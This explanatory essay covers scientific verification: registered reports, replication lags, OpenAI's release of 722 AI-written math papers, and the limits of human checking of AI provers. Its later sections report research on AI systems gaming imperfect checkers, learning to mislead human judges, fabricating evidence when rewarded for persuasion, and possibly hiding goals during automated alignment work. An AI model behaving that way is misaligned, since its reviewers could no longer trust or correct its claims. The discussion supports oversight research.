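Replication finds false claims after journals have published them. A *registered report* is meant to stop them from getting into journals in the first place, by having the journal decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Chambers and Tzavella describe the procedure, which for the nap study would go as follows:

1. The psychologists send the journal their question, hypothesis, methods and plan for analyzing the data. They state how many students they will test and what they will do about students who can't fall asleep.
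2. Referees review the plan. They can ask for a larger sample or a better memory test while there is still time to change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal gives *in-principle acceptance*. It promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided that the psychologists follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence.
4. The psychologists register the approved plan in a public archive, sometimes with a delay before others can read it, and then run the study.
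5. They send in the complete paper. They may add analyses they thought of later, but have to label them as exploratory. The referees check whether the psychologists kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow. They may not reopen the debate about the methods, and the editor may not reject the paper because of how the results turned out.

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest after a reform that included paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. Registered reports change researchers' incentives in a similar way, because their reward, publication, no longer depends on getting a particular answer.

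Two journals independently proposed the registered report format in 2012. By the time Chambers and Tzavella wrote, 295 journals offered it, but only 81 had published a completed report.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

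They consider less selective reporting a plausible reason for the gap, but there are others. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that authors guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who were already careful. They propose comparing registered and ordinary papers by the same authors, and judging how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

These alternatives might explain the low figure for registered reports, but not the high figure for ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. To reach 96% without selection, psychologists would need to test almost exclusively true hypotheses, in much larger studies than they usually run. Selection of some kind must account for a good part of the gap.

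### A retraction among the reformers

In November 2023, a paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to show that careful methods make findings more likely to replicate. The team included the head of the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that campaigns for such methods and supported the 2015 replication project. They had tested 16 new findings using large samples, open methods and *preregistration* (publicly stating a study's plan in advance), according to the news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. They reported a replication rate of 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses.

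The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had found that the project originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink in later studies, as they explain in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. That idea would contradict the known laws of nature, and the data did not support it. The project's researchers moved most of that result to a supplement and wrote about replicability instead, using measures and analyses they had not preregistered, although the paper stated otherwise.

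Jessica (2024), a computer scientist, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the journal asked her to review the paper during its investigation, which took more than seven months. She looked for the preregistered plans of the pilot studies and found only a handful. Before publication, she writes, referees had complained that details of the pilots were missing. Afterward, she doubted that preregistration and open data do much to make weak research solid.

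The retraction removes one piece of evidence that these methods raise replication rates, but it doesn't show that they fail. The project's public files helped outsiders find the problem. The retraction also shows that publishing a plan achieves little unless someone compares it with the finished paper. Referees have to make that comparison for a registered report, but ordinary preregistration may not require anyone to do it.

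### Years of waiting

Tyner and colleagues write that whether any given study replicated "does not matter much in the long run", because evidence from many studies accumulates. That can take many years. The Open Science Collaboration published its results seven years after the original studies. SCORE began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026, according to the Center for Open Science, when the papers were seven to seventeen years old. In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, Amaral, Neves and colleagues expected results in 2021, but the pandemic and problems with suppliers postponed many experiments, and the results came out years late.

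Most studies are never replicated. Someone who spends a year repeating another person's experiment can expect less credit than for finding something new. One proposed remedy is for journals to commit to publishing every sound replication of the findings they publish. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote, only *Royal Society Open Science* had fully adopted this policy.

After a failed replication appears, other researchers often keep citing the original study. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 articles from 2008 that had a replication published in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations of the original by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference small enough to be chance. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited the original also cited the replication.

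A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), found a somewhat stronger response. It covers 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimates that their citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years. The drop grew over time, which may be why the earlier study found so little change. Citation counts are a crude measure, because some authors cite a paper to criticize it. Still, the papers kept most of their citations on average, after a result that should have sharply lowered many readers' confidence in them.

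A registered report avoids part of this wait because referees check the plan before the study begins, though the researchers can't start until the referees finish. Some journals instead let authors run the study first and hide the results from the referees. This saves time, but the referees can no longer improve the design, and the authors can still choose the analysis that gives the result they want.

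### AI systems as replicators

AI systems can already do much of the work of re-running an analysis. Tucker (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, describes a test of 221 tasks from four disciplines, in which agents received the original data and code. Some results were fully reproducible, so a failure to reproduce them is the agent's fault. Others were impossible to reproduce because data were missing, which can expose an agent that reports a number it had no way to calculate. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better.

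Agents find it harder to reproduce results when they have to write the code themselves from the paper's description. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors that the strongest agents produced matched the published values exactly after rounding. They had more trouble getting a whole table or paper right. The test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

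When an agent's number differs from the published one, someone has to work out whether the agent misread the paper or the authors made a mistake. Miske and colleagues faced the same problem with papers for which they had data but no code, and they reproduced 43% of them exactly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts individual numbers and the other counts papers, but they suggest that missing code makes reproduction harder for both people and AI systems. If journals required authors to share data and code, an agent could check each paper before publication for a small fraction of the cost of hiring an analyst.

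Replication needs new data, so AI systems can help with some studies much more than others. For 66 of its 164 papers, SCORE used existing data that the original study had not analyzed, such as another survey on the same subject. These replications succeeded about as often as those that collected new data (51% against 48%). An agent could find a suitable survey and write the analysis without recruiting participants. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle replication in the social and behavioral sciences. But an agent can't shorten the time mice take to grow, or the decades needed to study how a preschool program affects adult earnings.

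Some researchers try to avoid the wait by having language models play the participants. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) cites work in which simulated people gave results close to the human ones for more than 130 studies of media effects. It also warns that such models often miss how an effect depends on context. A more basic problem is that a model may have learned the original finding from its training data, along with hundreds of papers that took it for granted, so the simulated participants could confirm the finding even if it was false. They may be useful for trying out a questionnaire, but they can't replace new evidence from people.

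### Which AI claims can wait

Some claims by AI systems can be replicated before anyone has to rely on them. If a system predicts that a new alloy will resist rust, two laboratories can make and test it before anyone builds a bridge with it. Drug candidates have to pass trials whether or not an AI system proposed them.

The registered report suits such claims well. The AI system, as the author, would have to state its prediction and its plan for analyzing the data before the laboratory begins. This matters more for an AI agent than for a person, because an agent can try a hundred analyses in an afternoon. If the analyses were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be over 99%. The safeguard works only if the data don't exist yet, because the date on a plan for a public dataset doesn't prove that the agent hadn't already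 looked at the data.

Other claims are useful only if people act on them at once. A doctor who asks an AI system about a patient's chest pain needs an answer that day. Nobody can replicate the case, though the hospital can test the system on past patients beforehand to learn how often it is wrong. Such testing protects patients on average, but it doesn't tell the doctor whether today's answer is wrong. A forecast that a particular bank will fail this month can be tested only once, and if regulators close the bank because of it, they may never learn whether it was right. When a decision can't be undone, a later replication can only help with future decisions.

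Claims about AI systems can go out of date as fast as audits of AI companies. If a company replaces its model while an outside team is still repeating the original safety tests, the team can find out whether the company's report was honest, but not whether the new model is safe.

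## What happens when claims outnumber checkers

Referees, auditors and replication teams work slowly. For a long time this was tolerable because claims also took a lot of work to make. A mathematician might spend a year on a proof that a referee reads in a day or two. That work limited the number of papers journals received and discouraged people from submitting proofs they did not believe in. In the June test of AI provers, by contrast, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote solutions to ten research problems for $117.

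### A limit on checking

Kallel and El Louadi describe the problem with a simple model. Let H be the hours that experts in a field can spend on checking each year, and let a be the hours that one check takes. The experts can then check H/a claims a year, however many claims people and AI systems produce.

Suppose fifty specialists each give 40 hours a year, for a total (H) of 2,000 hours, and each check takes 40 hours. They can check 50 claims a year. If 300 arrive each year, 250 go unchecked, and after three years the backlog is 750 claims, which would take them fifteen years to check.

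Human mathematics had a partial safeguard against this, because the same people wrote and refereed the papers. If each paper needs one referee, and every author referees one paper for each one they submit, checking keeps up however fast the field grows. Checking falls behind when a company releases hundreds of papers and referees none.

Kallel and El Louadi assume that *H* will stay roughly fixed for years, since training a specialist takes that long. They also think that *a* cannot fall much, because what remains to be checked takes expertise. The second assumption is too pessimistic for some claims. If a theorem has a Lean proof and its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, an expert may need an hour instead of 40. A vaguely written proof can take far more than 40 hours and still leave the expert unsure. The number of claims that experts can check therefore depends heavily on the form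 they arrive in.

### OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026

The largest test so far came when OpenAI posted 722 AI-written papers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

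That estimate leaves out failed attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, about one in eleven. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a year of a mathematician's time.

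The figure of 372 is the number of problems, or families of closely related results, and one family can have several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 73 papers in 40 families in theoretical computer science. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column, counts 377 claimed proofs.

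Counts of the papers with Lean code differ much more. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported on October 8 that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%). A day later Quanta Magazine put the share at 42% and rising. In November Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers had some Lean code, and gave a count of 290 theorems.

OpenAI kept adding code, but probably not fast enough to double the total in a day. More likely, 162 is a count of problems, since it is 44% of 372. None of these figures measures how many main theorems Lean has verified, because some of the code does not state its paper's main theorem.

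The release included a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof superseded this result six weeks later. The 199-page proof came with Lean code, and its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so an expert could check the statement quickly.

Another paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. It is only 62 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that it depends on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those results by October 10, so a reader who wants to rely on the paper has to check three papers.

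Such dependencies had already caused trouble. On October 7, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said the process was iterative, as it is for other research manuscripts.

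Three withdrawals out of 722 papers would be an error rate of 0.4% if all the papers had been checked, but nobody could have read most of them in a day. OpenAI warned in the repository that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

### How mathematicians responded

An algebraic topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians now had to check everything OpenAI produced or concede that all the conjectures were proved. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, said several papers in his field were too sketchy to count as proofs, let alone proofs a person could verify, though he could not point to a specific flaw in them. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile but thought it was needlessly hard to read.

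The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship, and Tao reposted the statement on his blog. In the model, a boycott lowers H. Experts check as volunteers and may spend fewer hours checking the work of a producer who annoys them.

Others were more positive. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning, said the release clearly included major advances. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group before the release and promised to pay for workshops on major AI results, which could raise H.

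The release was small compared with the ordinary flow of papers. A mathematics referee typically spends nine hours on a paper, so reading all 722 would take about 6,500 hours, and mathematics has many thousands of researchers to share the work. But few of them can judge any particular paper, and those few had already planned other work for October.

### Requiring formal proofs

In 2025 the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed that AI-generated proofs should not count as proofs until a proof assistant has checked them. She defended the proposal in *Discussion* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), an online conversation among Lean users. She deliberately set a higher standard for AI than for people, arguing that human authors have more evidence for a proof than they write down, so they can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake.

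Her rule would have kept out all three withdrawn papers, since none had Lean code. It would also have kept out more than half of the release, presumably including many correct results.

Timothy Chow raised two objections. One was that there is no clean line between human and AI proofs. Chow had served on a prize committee that honored a proof which relied on a Mathematica notebook, and asked whether the rule would have disqualified it. This objection has become stronger. By late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

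Chow also worried that most people would lie about using AI if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant. This objection is weaker now that AI can do much of that work. GPT-6 Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. But authors without access to such systems would still be at a disadvantage, and someone would still have to read the formal statements.

Tao suggested in the same discussion that authors could compromise by formalizing only the most intricate part of an argument and justifying the rest in the usual way. The machine would then check the part where referees are most likely to get lost, provided the author chooses correctly.

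### Caps and fees

Limiting submissions is simpler. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before journals review them, capped each submitter at two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

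Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The total might have risen even more without the cap, but such a cap restrains only people who would have posted more than two papers and doesn't limit the number of submitters.

A cap also has no effect on producers who publish elsewhere. OpenAI put its 722 papers on GitHub, so it avoided the 30 years a single submitter would need to post them on arXiv at two a month. The cap does delay a productive human author who has three good papers ready in the same month.

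Fees could pay for checking as well as discourage careless claims. A fee of $3,000 would cover 40 hours of checking at $75 an hour. For 722 papers, the fees would total about $2.2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But a $3,000 fee could stop a graduate student from submitting. Journals could waive the fee for individuals, though a company might then submit through individuals.

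Kallel and El Louadi want journals to create a named and, where possible, paid role for checking that a formal statement matches the intended question. Payment might persuade specialists to give more hours, but it can't quickly create new specialists. If the AI company chose and paid the reviewer directly, the reviewer would have the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

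### AI systems as first readers

Tao imagines journals using AI tools to flag papers with inadequate verification, missing citations or incoherent writing, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. He does not think these tools can replace human referees.

AI systems can find real errors, as they did in Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the models that Naik and colleagues tested passed some flawed proofs. The tool in *LeanSide* rarely did so, but it faulted 27% of the correct proofs.

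A filter with errors like these could still help a lot. Suppose 60 of the 300 claims in the earlier example are correct. If the experts pick 50 at random, they will find about 10 correct ones. If a filter first rejects 27% of the correct claims and 90% of the wrong ones, 44 correct claims and 24 wrong ones will remain. If the experts check 50 of these 68 at random, they will find about 32 correct claims, roughly three times as many.

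The filter also throws out 16 correct claims that no expert will see. A journal can reduce this harm by using the filter to rank papers instead of rejecting them. It can also send a few low-ranked papers to referees to learn how often the filter is wrong.

The gain disappears if provers learn to satisfy the filter. Suppose AI companies run their papers through the same filter and rewrite them until they pass, and the filter now lets through half of the wrong claims. It passes 120 wrong claims and the 44 correct ones, so the experts' 50 checks find only about 13 correct claims. Journals could keep their filters secret or change them often, but a filter built from the same model as the prover may miss the same errors from the start.

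### Making the producer explain

Riehl also thinks that as mathematical writing gets easier to produce, authors should take on more of the work that readers now do. Kallel and El Louadi list what producers of AI results should disclose, including the number of problems attempted, the total cost counting failures, who reviewed the formal statements, and which definitions are new. OpenAI did not say in its August release how many problems the model had attempted. It gave the number in its October release, but Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

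Requiring a written explanation does little to limit the number of claims, because an AI system can write one as easily as it writes a proof. Requiring a person to answer questions, as DeMillo and Lipton propose, would limit the number much more. If someone at OpenAI had needed to spend 40 hours preparing to defend each of the 372 results, the release would have taken nearly 15,000 hours of human work. Making a claim would again take substantial human work, and referees would have someone to question, as Katz questioned Wiles.

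The Leiden Declaration, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* places in June 2026, also puts people at the center by reserving mathematical credit for humans. Thousands of mathematicians have signed it. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Naming a person makes it clear whom to ask, but that person may not know the answer, as with Alpöge and the Riemann hypothesis. A strict rule that somebody must be able to explain a result would have delayed that theorem.

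### Leaving most results unread

DeMillo and Lipton argue that posting a result does not oblige anyone to read it. Mathematicians already ignore most published theorems, and they could wait to check a result until someone needs it. This would save expert time for the claims that matter most.

Even an unread paper can do harm, though. If a company says it has solved a problem, a student may be reluctant to spend three years on it, since there may be no credit for solving it second. If the company's proof is wrong, the problem stays open and fewer people work on it. Tao has warned that undigested AI solutions, even correct ones, can discourage people from looking for more illuminating solutions.

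Clear labels would reduce this harm. Kallel and El Louadi suggest four levels. At the lowest, a kernel has checked the proof. At the second, the producer has also separated the formal statement so that others can examine it. At the third, a named expert has examined the statement. At the highest, someone has published an argument that the statement matches the original question. A student could then tell that a problem is probably closed if its solution has reached the third level, and may well still be open if the only evidence is a sketchy paper with no Lean code.

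## Where the human institutions fail as models for AI provers

People built refereeing, auditing and replication to check other people's work. These institutions don't need to examine everything because they can rely on several assumptions about people. Most authors are trying to be right and have reputations to lose. Their checkers had similar training and know where such work goes wrong. A second checker may catch what the first one missed, other people can correct mistakes later, and everyone roughly agrees on what a correct result is. An AI prover can undermine each of these assumptions, some more than others.

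### A prover that keeps trying

Referees depend most on errors being honest mistakes. They skip familiar steps because an honest author doesn't hide errors where a referee is unlikely to look. Replicators likewise assume that the original authors really ran the study. Auditors are supposed to plan for fraud, but EY's audits of Wirecard show how much they sometimes still rely on documents being genuine.

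An AI system can violate this assumption without intending to deceive. Suppose it works on a problem it can't solve, so all its proofs are wrong, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong proofs. If the system makes 500 independent attempts and submits whatever passes, the chance that at least one wrong proof gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The checker is as accurate as before, but repeated attempts are likely to find its mistakes. A mathematician who needs a year for each attempt could never make 500. To keep the chance below 5% over 500 attempts, the checker could accept no more than about one wrong proof in 10,000.

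Usually some attempts are correct. Suppose one in a hundred is, and the checker accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones. About half of the accepted proofs are wrong, and more attempts don't change that share.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on programming problems. They treated a benchmark's short test suite as the checker and used a longer suite to find out which programs really worked. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the short suite but failed the long one. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, however many attempts they made. When wrong programs were counted as harmful, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

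Google DeepMind met the same problem in mathematics. In December 2025 it ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems that a database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the agent's own AI checker passed 212 of the answers. People could determine whether 200 of these were correct, and 137 of the 200 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Most of the problems were probably too hard for the agent, so most of the answers that reached its checker were wrong. Newer systems solve far more problems, which helps, but people also give them harder ones.

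### Training on approval

Repeated attempts only select from what a system already produces, while training makes the system produce more of whatever earned a reward. If the reward is human approval, a wrong answer that people approve of is rewarded as much as a right one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, with automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. Training barely improved correctness. But on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another.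 For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. A model rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) describes a serious flaw in the experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that for about 87% of them the model could no longer work out the answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, wasn't given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues supplied full stories and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They redid only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human tests. They still accept that optimizing for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

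People accepted more wrong answers in the original study, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The correction suggests that the effect is more of a worry when the judge can't see enough to recognize a right answer, as may often be true of a checker facing a more capable prover. Being right is a good way to win approval from a judge who can recognize right answers, but otherwise training has little to reward except sounding right. The effect is uncertain even when the judge can't recognize right answers, because when Chandna and colleagues used the newer model with the stories still cut, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall.

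Language models can be convincing when they are wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people paid to persuade tried to talk quiz-takers into right or wrong answers. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered the quiz-takers' accuracy. Nobody trained Claude for the task, so the experiment can't show how such training would affect its persuasiveness.

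Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade, using records of old trials at London's Old Bailey. One model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for how far it moved another model, acting as juror, toward conviction. With a skeptical juror who started at a 10% chance of conviction, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised that to 59% on average before training and 96% after. Over the same training, its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

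Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but the models were rewarded for persuasion whether they argued logically or made things up. Not all of the fabrication was deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, even when the researchers asked them outside the trial. A prover can therefore sincerely make the mistakes that its checker rewards.

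The juror was an AI model, so the results are weak evidence of how easily people would be swayed. The inventions became easier for an unchanged model to spot, which suggests that training made them effective on this juror without making them subtle. The best remedy combined advice on acceptable methods, some clean examples and a penalty for misconduct. But someone has to detect an invention before it can be penalized, which was feasible here because each case came with a complete list of evidence.

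A flawed checker doesn't always do much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 programming tasks. Some models were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing roughly a hundred extra ones. Of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, about half were actually wrong. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the two groups of models scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on new tasks. The models had made the same mistakes before training, so the weak tests seem to have selected existing errors without teaching new ones. The models were very small and had little training, and Zhang doesn't claim that the result extends to larger ones.

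### Authors without careers

Referees check a paper less carefully when it comes from someone with a good reputation to protect. An AI model has no career to ruin. The company behind it can lose customers, but that risk is only a weak restraint on any one of the hundreds of claims the model makes.

Two proposed rules would make a human's reputation depend on a proof found by AI. Feng and colleagues think people should write mathematics papers even when an AI system found a correct proof, because authors are accountable for their work and only humans can bear that responsibility. Tao suggests a stricter rule, that authors should publish a result only if they can show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

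Reputation is also a record of past accuracy. Researchers can build this record more easily for an AI system than for a human author, who would not agree to be tested on thousands of problems. But the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that a system may perform differently after an update or on another subject, and therefore wants independent audits to continue even after a system has earned trust.

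### Unfamiliar mistakes

Referees find errors partly because they were trained like the author and have made similar mistakes themselves. Idrissi worries that an AI argument can contain one bad step, such as an unnoticed extra assumption, among a great deal of sensible mathematics. He currently trusts AI arguments less than those of a colleague whose work he knows.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute call errors that don't resemble human ones "alien mistakes". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a test of another model's honesty and puts the test's purpose in the file name, where the other model can read it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

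Questioning the author may also work less well when the author is an AI. Katz's questions exposed the flaw in Wiles's proof because Wiles admitted that he had no answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate checker disagreed. DeepSeek's developers then also rewarded the model for accurate self-assessment.

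### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches wrong claims that the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong claims, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, 5.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same claims.

Replication relies heavily on independence, which is why the Brazilian project used three laboratories for each experiment. Human checkers are often not fully independent, as when two referees skip the same lemma, and AI checkers may be even less so.

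Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. When models judged other models' answers, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks a wrong answer as right.

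More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer.

Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. Neither result includes a human comparison, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives one for forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. In earlier research, the typical range for human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3.

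Running one checker several times has the same weakness. The system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight runs of an AI checker approve it. This helps when a run misses a flaw by chance, and the system beat a strong GPT-5.5 baseline. But eight runs can't catch a mistake that the model misses every time, and they reject more correct proofs than a single run would. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that 20 leading models still fall short of expert-level agreement.

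Idrissi asks two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation. This is a sensible way to use checkers that share errors. He can judge an objection on its merits, whichever model raised it, but the models' agreement is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent.

### Later correction and agreed standards

Scientists and mathematicians can often correct a published mistake later, as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. But a mistaken assurance that an AI system is safe may lead someone to switch it on before the mistake is corrected.

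All the institutions need some agreement on what counts as correct. Mathematicians have the most, since they largely agree on what follows from what. Auditors have written accounting standards, though deciding what is material takes judgment, and replicators still argue over what counts as a successful replication. An AI prover is held to whatever standard its field has, and many of the questions people most want to ask it have no agreed standard.

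| Assumption | Who relies on it most | Does it hold for an AI prover? | Does a sound kernel need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are mostly honest | Referees | Even honest errors can end up where the checker misses them | No |
| The author has a reputation to lose | Referees | Only for the people and companies behind the system | No |
| The checker shares the author's training | Referees | Partly, since some AI errors look unfamiliar to people | No |
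| Checkers err independently | Replicators | Poorly, if the checkers are AI models too | No, but extra kernels guard against bugs |
| Others can correct mistakes later | Replicators | Only if nobody has to act on the claim first | No |
| There is an agreed standard of correctness | All of them | Only where the field has one | Yes |

### What a sound kernel changes

Tao describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Formal verification therefore answers much of the argument so far. If a kernel never accepts a wrong proof, no wrong attempt gets through, whether there are 500 or five million. Repeated attempts then become an advantage, because the system can keep trying until it finds a correct proof. Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as the exception to their ceiling for this reason.

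Proof-assistant kernels have had bugs, and a prover that searched for them would again be selecting proofs that exploit the checker's errors. But developers can fix a kernel bug and rerun every proof, which is easier than correcting a blind spot that human reviewers share.

The kernel doesn't catch a badly chosen question, so a prover rewarded for passing can still benefit from errors in the question. Of the 63 technically correct answers that Feng and colleagues identified, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. In some cases the error was in the database or in Erdős's own statement of the problem. Those proofs were in prose, but a kernel would also have accepted correct formal versions of them.

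### Claims with no formal statement

For many important claims, nobody can write a formal statement that captures the question. Suppose an AI system forecasts a 20% chance of war between two countries within five years. A kernel could confirm that the figure follows from a certain model of politics, but not that the model fits the world. Researchers can score a forecaster on many past questions, but this gives some evidence of its average accuracy and much less of its accuracy on a rare event unlike those in the test.

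People can also disagree about what a policy should achieve. Closing small hospitals might save lives overall but leave some villages an hour from the nearest emergency room. People who accept both predictions could still disagree about whether to close the hospitals, and no proof can settle that unless they first agree on how much each outcome matters.

A safety argument for an AI system has a similar gap. Someone could prove that a program never sends data to an unapproved address, because that is a precise property. "This system will not try to deceive its users" is much harder to make precise, since it depends on what counts as deception and on situations the developers haven't thought of.

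This gap matters for a popular plan to use AI agents for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Bowkis and colleagues cite versions of it by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. In their outline, developers first confirm that their current agents aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own. These agents then help produce evidence about the next generation, which does the same for the one after it. People hand over more of the work as the agents improve. Proponents hope that each generation can do the research needed to make the next one safe, if the next one is only slightly more capable.

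Parts of this work have clear tests. Code for an experiment either runs or crashes, and experts can agree on whether a mathematical result is proved. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks "crisp". Their objection concerns "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria, and especially those where human judgment is systematically wrong. The plan ends with a fuzzy task, estimating how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely test that estimate by releasing the system and waiting, so researchers have to measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and judge what the results mean.

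Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if every agent is honest. Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers don't notice. Arguments about very capable systems may also use concepts that no reviewer understands.

It is also hard to combine evidence from several papers. Suppose ten papers each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if they all rely on an assumption about how AI models work that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is, that chance is at least 10%. Even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly, an overall conclusion that treats their errors as independent would be far too confident.

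Bowkis and colleagues accept that human alignment researchers have the same trouble. They give good reasons to expect automated research to be worse, but they don't measure how much worse. A developer who rejects the plan still has to rely on human research, which is slower and also flawed, so a fair comparison would need error rates for both kinds of research.

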